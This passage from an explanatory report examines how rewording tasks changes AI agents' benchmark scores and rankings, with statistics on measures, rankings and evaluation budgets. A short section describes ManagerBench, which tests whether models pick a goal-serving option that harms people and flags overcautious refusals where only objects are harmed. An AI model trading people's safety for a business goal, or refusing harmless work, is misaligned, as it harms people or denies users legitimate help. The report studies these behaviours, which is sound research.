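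There is less evidence that a model's size affects its sensitivity. Companies don't publish the sizes of these models, but Google offers Flash as the lighter line and Pro as the more capable one. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a higher ratio than 2.5 Flash on GAIA and a lower one on τ-bench. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a higher ratio than 3.1 Pro on both, but it is also newer. In RealSWE, the study of coding agents, casual style had no significant effect on either DeepSeek V4 Pro or the lighter V4 Flash.

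The best test of reasoning would run one model at several levels of effort. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a ratio of 0.894 at very high effort, against 0.872 for plain GPT-5.2 in the later results. That gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Reasoning models' average advantage could also come from being newer, since the oldest models in the study, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, are not reasoning models.

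### Accuracy and robustness across all agents

An earlier GAIA table from Princeton seemed to show a threshold at 37% accuracy. The six agents above it had ratios of at least 0.87, with an average of 0.90, and the six below it had ratios between 0.60 and 0.84, with an average of 0.72.

This pattern does not appear in Princeton's latest GAIA table. The eight agents above 37% range from 0.69 to 0.96 and average 0.84, while the seven below range from 0.66 to 1.00 and average 0.80. Princeton repaired the GAIA harness between the two tables and also tested different models, so it is unclear which change removed the threshold.

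Agents with similar accuracy can have very different ratios. One agent has an accuracy of 68.5% on the original questions and a ratio of 0.77, while another has an accuracy of 73.3% and a ratio of 0.96. GPT-5.2 has an accuracy of 33.2% and a ratio of 0.73, while an agent with an accuracy of 34.4% has a ratio of 1.00. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and ratio is 0.42, which is below the roughly 0.51 needed for significance at the 0.05 level with that many agents.

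On τ-bench, there is no sign that more accurate agents have higher ratios. In Princeton's March 2026 results for 13 agents, the correlation between accuracy and ratio was 0.09. One agent with an accuracy of 32.1% had a ratio of 1.00, while another with 83.1% had a ratio of 0.93. The correlation was 0.19 in Princeton's results for the original 50 tasks, which include the 24 faulty ones. In the latest results, it was about −0.3, based on ratios calculated from Princeton's averages.

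The τ-bench ratios are too noisy to rule out a moderate relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a ratio of 0.79 on the 26 verified tasks but 0.92 on the full set of 50, and the figures may come from different runs. Weak agents can also have surprisingly high ratios, such as Claude 3 Haiku's 1.00. The later Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 42.3% of tasks in the March results and had the lowest ratio in the table, 0.737, according to Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

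### How the measure can reverse the answer

Two invented agents show why a ratio and a difference in percentage points may disagree.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success, original wording | 90% | 30% |
| Success, reworded | 75% | 20% |
| Percentage points lost | 15 | 10 |
| Ratio | 0.83 | 0.67 |

A is more robust by the ratio, because it keeps five-sixths of its success rate while B keeps two-thirds. B is more robust by the difference, because rewording causes 10 extra failures per hundred tasks for B and 15 for A. Both descriptions are correct. A company that wants to know how many more complaints to expect needs the difference. The ratio is more useful for judging how much of a success rate measured with the original wording would remain with other wordings.

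The ratio can make agents with a low initial success rate look more sensitive. A loss of about 4 points gave Claude 3 Haiku a ratio of 0.66 on GAIA, but the same loss would leave Gemini 3.5 Flash with about 0.94. The difference in points can understate the sensitivity of weak agents because of a floor effect, since an agent that completes 4% of tasks can't lose more than 4 points however badly it handles rewording.

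There is also a ceiling effect. An agent that completes close to 100% of its tasks probably finds most of them easy, so it may complete them even if it slightly misreads the instructions. Its robustness could disappear on harder tasks.

One way to allow for both effects is to compare odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An agent that completes 80% of tasks has odds of 4 to 1. Suppose rewording halves every agent's odds. An agent with an original success rate of p then has a new rate of

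p′ = p / (2 − p)

and its ratio is 1/(2 − p).

| Original success | Reworded success | Percentage points lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 | 0.95 |

Rewording has the same effect on all four agents' odds of success, but the ratio rises steadily with accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the ratio would conclude that stronger agents are less sensitive, while one who looked at percentage points would find middling agents the most sensitive. Odds may not be the right scale either, because nobody has shown that wording affects agents in this way. The example shows only that the ratio can rise even when all the agents understand rewordings equally well.

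The choice of measure changes the direction of the trend in the latest GAIA results.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | What the trend suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | +0.42 | Stronger agents are less sensitive |
| Percentage points lost | +0.40 | Stronger agents are more sensitive |
| Fall in the logarithm of the odds | +0.23 | Stronger agents are slightly more sensitive |

Agents above 37% accuracy lost an average of 9.7 points, compared with 5.3 for those below. None of the three correlations is significant, so the table does not support a firm conclusion about whether stronger agents are more or less sensitive.

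### Small, large and fine-tuned household agents

Larger models seem less affected by rewording on ALFWorld-Para, the household test with reworded instructions. Kim and colleagues report a relative drop in success of 21% for their largest model, with 24 billion parameters, and of 43% to 46% for models with 7 or 8 billion. The last column of the table below shows how many times smaller the odds of success became.

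| Model | Original | Reworded | Points lost | Relative drop | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3-24B | 80.7% | 63.8% | 16.9 | 21% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.1% | 60.1% | 22.0 | 27% | 3.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 63.9% | 49.0% | 14.9 | 23% | 1.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 31.4% | 17.8% | 13.6 | 43% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 29.0% | 25.0 | 46% | 2.9 |

Large models differ clearly from small ones only in how far their success rates fell relative to the original rates. Llama3.1-8B lost the fewest percentage points of the five models, and its odds of success fell by less than those of the 24-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the small models' low original success rates make it hard to distinguish sensitivity to paraphrase from general instability. The models differ in training as well as size. Qwen3-14B, for example, belongs to a newer generation than Qwen2.5-7B.

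Whether fine-tuning appears to make Qwen2.5-7B more robust depends on the measure. The fine-tuned version, GiGPO-7B, had a smaller relative drop (35%, compared with 46% for the original), but it lost more percentage points (34 compared with 25) and its odds fell by a larger factor (14 compared with 2.9). The two models also used different prompting methods, so fine-tuning isn't the only difference between them.

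The fine-tuned agent does better than other models on both kinds of instruction, but its advantage depends heavily on the original wording. It leads Qwen3-14B by 13.7 points on the original tasks and by 1.7 on the reworded ones.

Some rankings reverse when the tasks are reworded. Among the models with 1.5 billion parameters, StraTA-1.5B has the highest success rate on the original tasks, at 91.6%, but falls slightly behind GiGPO-1.5B on the reworded ones. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, one trained with the PPO method leads one trained with GRPO by 10.2 points on the original tasks but trails it by about one point after rewording.

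These reversals show a problem with using the original score to decide which model is stronger. A high score may come from general ability, which should help with unfamiliar wording, or from practice with the benchmark's own phrases, which may not help. The same problem arises with the robot models in IndustrialVLA-Bench, which scored nearly the same on the original tasks but far apart after rewording.

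### The strongest model in the email study

Chen and colleagues argue against relying on stronger models. They compared OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and the smaller gpt-5.4-mini with Kimi-K2.6, from another developer. With the original wording, gpt-5.6-terra did best of the three on both the email questions and ToolTalk. They then tested six styles and four dialects on each benchmark, making 20 comparisons per model. Performance changed significantly in 11 comparisons for gpt-5.6-terra, eight for gpt-5.4-mini and one for Kimi-K2.6.

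The number of significant results for a model depends on statistical power as well as the model's sensitivity. Ungrammatical requests lowered success on ToolTalk by 9.3 percentage points for both Kimi-K2.6 and gpt-5.6-terra, the strongest model, but the drop was significant, and therefore counted, only for gpt-5.6-terra. The same average loss is less likely to reach significance if a model's results vary more between tasks.

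The sizes of the losses are more informative. The table shows results for the two styles that hurt gpt-5.6-terra most on ToolTalk.

| Model | Original success | Indirect, points lost | Indirect, relative drop | Formal, points lost | Formal, relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-terra | 52.7% | 22.4 | 43% | 13.9 | 26% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 37.3% | 19.7 | 53% | 16.7 | 45% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 39.3% | 14.3 | 36% | 3.5 | 9% |

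With indirect requests, gpt-5.6-terra lost the most percentage points, but gpt-5.4-mini had the largest relative drop. With formal requests, gpt-5.4-mini lost the most by both measures. So the study doesn't show that the strongest model is the most sensitive, even though a count of significant results might suggest it.

But models with higher original success rates aren't always more robust. Kimi-K2.6 started well below gpt-5.6-terra and lost less by either measure in both styles. It also lost less than gpt-5.4-mini, which had nearly the same original success rate, so ceiling and floor effects can't explain much of the gap between those two. Other differences between the models, such as their training, may matter more than their strength, although ToolTalk has only 50 conversations and chance could account for part of the gap.

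A stronger model also can't make up for a search that misses the evidence it needs. When rambling questions caused the BM25 search program to miss the right email, all three models lost about the same amount of accuracy.

### Models from late 2026 and a fairer comparison

These results are weak evidence about models from the second half of 2026. As of late November, the newest models in Princeton University's results were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The email study included gpt-5.6-terra, which is newer than GPT-5.5, but no earlier model of the same class to compare it with. The phone study included GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tested the effect of guidance more than that of wording.

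Better models could in principle eliminate the problem, since an agent that completed every task in every wording would have no sensitivity to wording. Rabanser and colleagues accept a general version of this argument but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep replacing solved benchmarks with harder ones. Household agents can also succeed almost every time with one wording, as GiGPO-7B did at 95.8%, and still fail often with others.

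A fairer comparison would start with tasks that two agents complete equally often in the original wording. With equal starting rates, the ratio, the difference and the odds must all rank the agents' sensitivity in the same order. Researchers could run each original request ten times with each agent and keep the tasks that both complete at least nine times. They would then run those tasks again, in the original wording and in several checked rewordings. They need to repeat the original wording because some tasks will have passed the first selection by luck.

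One hundred such tasks with five rewordings each should be enough to detect a real difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 percentage points if failures were independent, and somewhat larger if they clustered in a few tasks. The two agents should use the same harness and differ in only one respect, such as two sizes of one model family, two successive releases, or one model at two levels of reasoning effort. Princeton's existing runs could supply a rough first version, since the researchers there have results for each task.

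Tasks that both agents can do are likely to be easier for the stronger one, which may give it more room to recover from a misreading. A company that upgrades its model and keeps giving it the same work benefits from this. To find out whether the stronger model also understands rewordings better, researchers would need a second comparison, in which each agent works on tasks near the limit of its own ability. If the stronger model's advantage appeared only on the shared tasks, a company that used it for harder work could expect as much trouble with wording as before.

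## What a score from a single wording can tell

If an agent scores 70% on a benchmark, it has completed 70% of the tasks with the particular wording used in the benchmark. Users will see a similar success rate only if their requests are about as easy for the agent to follow as the benchmark's instructions.

A benchmark's original wording may be easier for agents than what users write. Benchmark authors often polish their requests, as Yao and colleagues did when they revised those in τ-bench to remove ambiguity. Models may also have seen the text in training, and developers who test every new version of an agent on the same requests may gradually tune it to them. In a small test, Mizrahi and colleagues ran four early OpenAI models on ten simple language tasks. In 29 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the model scored higher with the original instruction than its estimated average over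 all paraphrases. For davinci, the oldest model, the average advantage was 21 percentage points.

But original wordings aren't always easier. Clarifying some unclear OSWorld instructions raised success rates, and casual rewrites of coding tasks in RealSWE made little difference on average.

### Best, average and worst wordings

The usefulness of a score from a single wording depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that writes its own requests, such as a nightly request to reconcile invoices, can try several wordings and keep the best. If customers write the requests, the company needs the agent's average success rate across their wordings. If failures are expensive, it should also know how the agent does with the worst wording a customer might plausibly use.

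Apart from chance, an agent's score on one wording is no higher than its score on the best wording in any set that includes it, and no lower than its score on the worst. The best and worst scores could both be far from the measured one. The measured score is a good estimate of the average only if the tested wording is typical of what users write, which can't be checked with one wording.

A model's best score across wordings can be far above its average. Mizrahi and colleagues found that Falcon-7B, a small open model, scored 74% on a rhyming task with its best instruction but averaged 17% across all the instructions. They suggest that developers who build a fixed instruction into a product should compare models by their best scores, while developers presenting a new model should report the average. They also advise checking the chosen instruction on new examples, because the highest of many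 noisy scores is partly luck.

For a product with many uses, they propose a combined score:

best × [1 − (best − average)]

Falcon-7B gets 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. A model that scored 60% with every instruction would get 0.60, even though its best score is lower than Falcon-7B's.

### When rankings change and when they hold

Readers often use benchmark scores to compare agents, and rewording the tasks can change the comparison. In ALFWorld-Para, the household test, rewording cut GiGPO-7B's lead over Qwen3-14B from 13.7 percentage points to 1.7 and reversed the order of two pairs of fine-tuned agents. In a third reversal in Kim and colleagues' results, GiGPO-7B leads StraTA-7B by 3.7 points on the original tasks but trails it by 0.7 after rewording. The new leader is ahead by only about a point in all three reversals, so it is safer to conclude that the original lead disappeared than that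 the other agent is better.

Princeton's GAIA results show a clearer reversal: the agent whose score fell the most started about 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 and ended about 4 points behind it.

The best evidence that rankings hold when the wording changes comes from models that answer once. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions, then built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly picking the original or one of its paraphrases for each question.

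They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. Tau was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than about 5% of pairs swapped. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%. When models are that far apart, most pairs stay in order even if every score falls by several points.

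In ALFWorld-Para, 15 of the 105 pairs among its 15 agents swap order when the tasks are reworded, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.71. Among the nine agents that completed more than 73% of the original tasks, 13 of 36 pairs swap and tau is only 0.28. The benchmark still separates strong agents from weak ones after rewording, but the order of the strong ones depends heavily on the wording.

The way researchers reword a benchmark also affects how stable its ranking is. Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased each question separately, so the effects mostly average out. Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instruction shared by a whole task, and in 15 of 25 tasks they found two versions that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. These were the most extreme pairs among many instructions, each tested on only 100 examples, so chance probably contributed. Still, the choice of instruction had a statistically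 significant effect in 21 of the 25 tasks.

Lunardi and colleagues found that scores were less stable than rankings. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did better with the original wording than with the mixed versions. Even small losses could produce that count, because random choices of paraphrase would move the average over nearly 14,000 test questions by only a fraction of a point. Across all models and benchmarks, average accuracy was about 59% on the originals and 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, though these averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

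The researchers suggest that models may have learned some of the original questions in training. The older the benchmark, the more models tended to do better with its original wording. This fits the explanation, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and, with only six benchmarks, not statistically significant.

### Benchmarks that checked their own wording

Some benchmark developers have tested whether their results depend on the wording. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) asks models to choose between a management decision that meets a business goal but harms people and one that is safe but less effective. A second set of scenarios, in which the harm is only to objects such as furniture, is meant to identify models that are too cautious.

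GPT-4o paraphrased the goal in each scenario, and the researchers checked a sample. They retested four models on both sets. The largest change was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose the safe option in 61% of the scenarios involving people, up from 56%. The other seven results changed by about a point or less. An added instruction stressing the goal's importance lowered some models' safety scores by more than 10 points, but it changes what the model is told to prioritise.

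The paraphrases in this check changed only the goal, not the description of the situation or the two options. The models also chose between A and B without using tools, so the results don't show whether paraphrasing would affect a longer task.

In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out the stages of an authorised attack on a computer system, such as finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. They wrote one paraphrase of each prompt template, and two authors checked that it kept the original meaning. They then repeated the tests on three models using the paraphrases.

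The paraphrases changed the 24 scores by an average of 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed 19 of them by no more than 0.03. The largest change was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which found 25% of the known weaknesses instead of 41%. The main conclusions stayed the same because all three models were still poor at choosing the next step of an attack and at writing exploits that worked.

The paraphrased templates in PentestEval left the input data unchanged, so they could not reveal whether models were sensitive to how that data was written. Another of the paper's results shows that they were. Models often misread version ranges written in symbols, such as "5.0.0 ≤ ThinkPHP5 ≤ 5.0.23", but understood the same range in plain language. These misreadings caused about half the observed errors when models had to decide which weaknesses applied to a system.

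A single paraphrase can show that a result doesn't depend on the exact original words, and it may expose a serious problem, but it can't show how much scores vary across wordings or how low the worst score is. If one in five wordings would seriously lower a model's score, a randomly chosen paraphrase has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Five random paraphrases would all miss it 33% of the time, and ten would all miss it 11% of the time. Even if none of ten random paraphrases seriously lowers the score, the 95% upper limit on the share of wordings that would is 26%.

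ManagerBench has hundreds of different goals, so its check gives a fairly precise average for GPT-4o's style of paraphrasing. The check doesn't show what would happen with another style, such as indirect requests.

### Dividing a fixed number of runs

Researchers can use their runs to test more tasks, more wordings of each task or more repeats of each wording. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a researcher can run an agent 500 times. If the agent's average success rate is 72%, the outcomes have a total variance of about 0.20. Suppose 0.10 of this comes from differences between tasks, 0.04 from differences between wordings of the same task, and 0.06 from run-to-run variation.

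The table shows the standard error of the average success rate in percentage points, assuming the wordings are a random sample of what users write.

| Tasks | Wordings per task | Runs per wording | Error for these 100 tasks | Error for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |

Running five wordings once each gives a more precise average than running one wording five times, with the same number of runs. Using only 20 tasks makes the average much less precise, because those tasks may be unusually easy or hard. If the single wording is the benchmark's original and agents score 5 points higher on it than on the average wording, using it alone also overstates success by 5 points, however many times the researcher repeats it.

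The second design is poor for finding the worst wording, though, because it runs each wording only once. The researcher could first run three wordings of every task once, then spend the other 200 runs on tasks with mixed results. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) develops a similar method for repeated runs. It uses early results to give more runs to tasks with a success rate near 50%, where outcomes vary most. In the ideal allocation, a task with a 50% success rate gets about 2.3 times as many runs as one with a 95% rate.

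A few early successes can be misleading. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every wording of a task will pass all of its first three runs about half the time, so some of the later runs should go to tasks that looked easy. The researcher should also give every task equal weight in the overall score, or the tasks with extra runs will count too much.

Measurements on real benchmarks also support adding tasks before adding prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of dividing an evaluation budget on MMLU. Differences between questions explained most of the variation, while accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. But once every question had been used, spreading further runs over several prompts eventually halved the error compared with using one prompt.

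Extra repeats help less when an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails each task. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variance due to differences between tasks, for several models on a coding benchmark. The estimates ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Even unlimited repeats can reduce the standard error only to √ρ times its size with one run per task, a reduction of 23% when ρ is 0.59 and less than 3% when ρ is 0.95.

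If repeated runs of the same task nearly always give similar results, a few runs are enough to show this. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses this to calculate narrower confidence intervals in such cases.

A small trial can help researchers decide how many wordings to test. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) ran each query to AI search engines ten times, then drew thousands of smaller samples from those runs to see how many runs were needed for a stable estimate. Researchers could do the same with ten wordings of a few tasks.

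### Estimating many wordings from few runs

Testing every task with 100 wordings is usually too expensive, but researchers can estimate the results from a small share of the runs. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called PromptEval. It applies when the same prompt templates can be used with every question.

In its simplest form, PromptEval gives each template i a quality θ_i and each question j a difficulty β_j. The probability of a correct answer is

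P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − β_j)))

For a question with difficulty −1, a template with quality 0.5 gives an 82% chance of a correct answer, while one with quality −0.5 gives 62%. PromptEval estimates difficulty and quality from the runs researchers have done and predicts the results of the remaining runs. It then combines the observed and predicted results to score each template.

Suppose there are 100 templates and 1,000 questions, so a full test would take 100,000 runs. With only 2,000 runs, each template can be tested on 20 questions, and each question is used with two templates. A score based on 20 questions alone would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. PromptEval improves on this by using results from other templates to estimate how hard those 20 questions were. Maia Polo and colleagues found that it could accurately estimate the spread of scores across 100 MMLU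 templates with as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full.

The researchers interpret the 95th percentile of the estimated spread of scores as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median as typical performance, and the 5th percentile as a low result for a user unfamiliar with prompting.

Mizrahi and colleagues used a simpler search to find the best instruction. They tested about 175 instructions on ten examples each, the top 100 on ten more, and the final ten instructions on the remaining examples. With 100 examples per task, this takes 3,550 runs instead of the 17,500 needed to test every instruction on every example.

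Applying PromptEval to agents would be harder. An agent benchmark usually needs a separate rewording of each task, so there is no shared template whose quality can be estimated. Researchers could instead write every task in several styles, such as casual, formal and indirect. But the simple model assumes that a style changes the odds of success by the same factor on every task. It would miss a case where the word "novel" in one casual request confuses an agent but the other casual requests cause no trouble. To check for such effects, researchers would need to run some combinations of task and style more than once.

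### What to report

Rabanser and colleagues recommend replacing single-run scores in a fixed environment with tests that repeat each task and vary the conditions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends that benchmarks routinely include paraphrases, report relative drops and, where possible, publish the results of every run. Publishing every run would let other researchers calculate the worst-wording rate or compare two agents task by task.

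A useful report could still be short, as in this invented example: "Across 100 tasks, the agent succeeded in 72% of runs with the original wording (five runs per task) and 65% with casual rewordings (five per task, each run once), a fall of 7 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 11). Model X wrote the rewordings, and two people rejected 4% of them for changing the task." The report should also state the agent model, harness, temperature and grading method, and provide the rewordings.

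A report of a score should make clear what its interval covers. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests tool-using agents for unwanted side effects, does this well. It ran 11 models once on each of 201 tasks, built from 47 templates. Tasks from the same template are likely to give similar results, so the researchers resampled whole templates when calculating intervals. They state that the intervals reflect the choice of templates, so readers can tell that the intervals don't measure how results would change with different wordings.

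Cost is the most obvious objection to testing more wordings. Running each GAIA task five times in its original wording and once in each of five rewordings would take 1,650 runs per model, and long agent tasks can be expensive. But researchers who already repeat every task five times could replace some of those repeats with rewordings. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends sampling only until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out, which would save runs on agents whose results are already clear.

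Checking the rewordings also takes work. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing faulty paraphrases, about 10% to 16% of the total, hardly changed how models ranked, except on one task with an apparent grading error. But checking is still important for measuring an agent's absolute success rate.

Another objection is that new wordings would make scores impossible to compare with older ones. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the original wording and reporting its score separately. Averaging the original and reworded scores together would produce a number that can't be compared with either set of scores.

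Comparing future agents is harder. A fixed set of rewordings gives every agent the same test, but once it is published, it may enter training data, and developers may tune their agents to it. Rabanser and colleagues favour benchmarks that generate new variants, which also make answers harder for agents to find online. New variants may differ in difficulty, though, so researchers would need to rerun some older agents on each new set.

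A single clear wording is still enough for some purposes. If researchers want to know whether an agent can repair a particular kind of software fault when someone describes it properly, adding casual or indirect requests would only make the results harder to interpret. But the score is misleading if a company uses it to predict how often customers will succeed with requests they write themselves.
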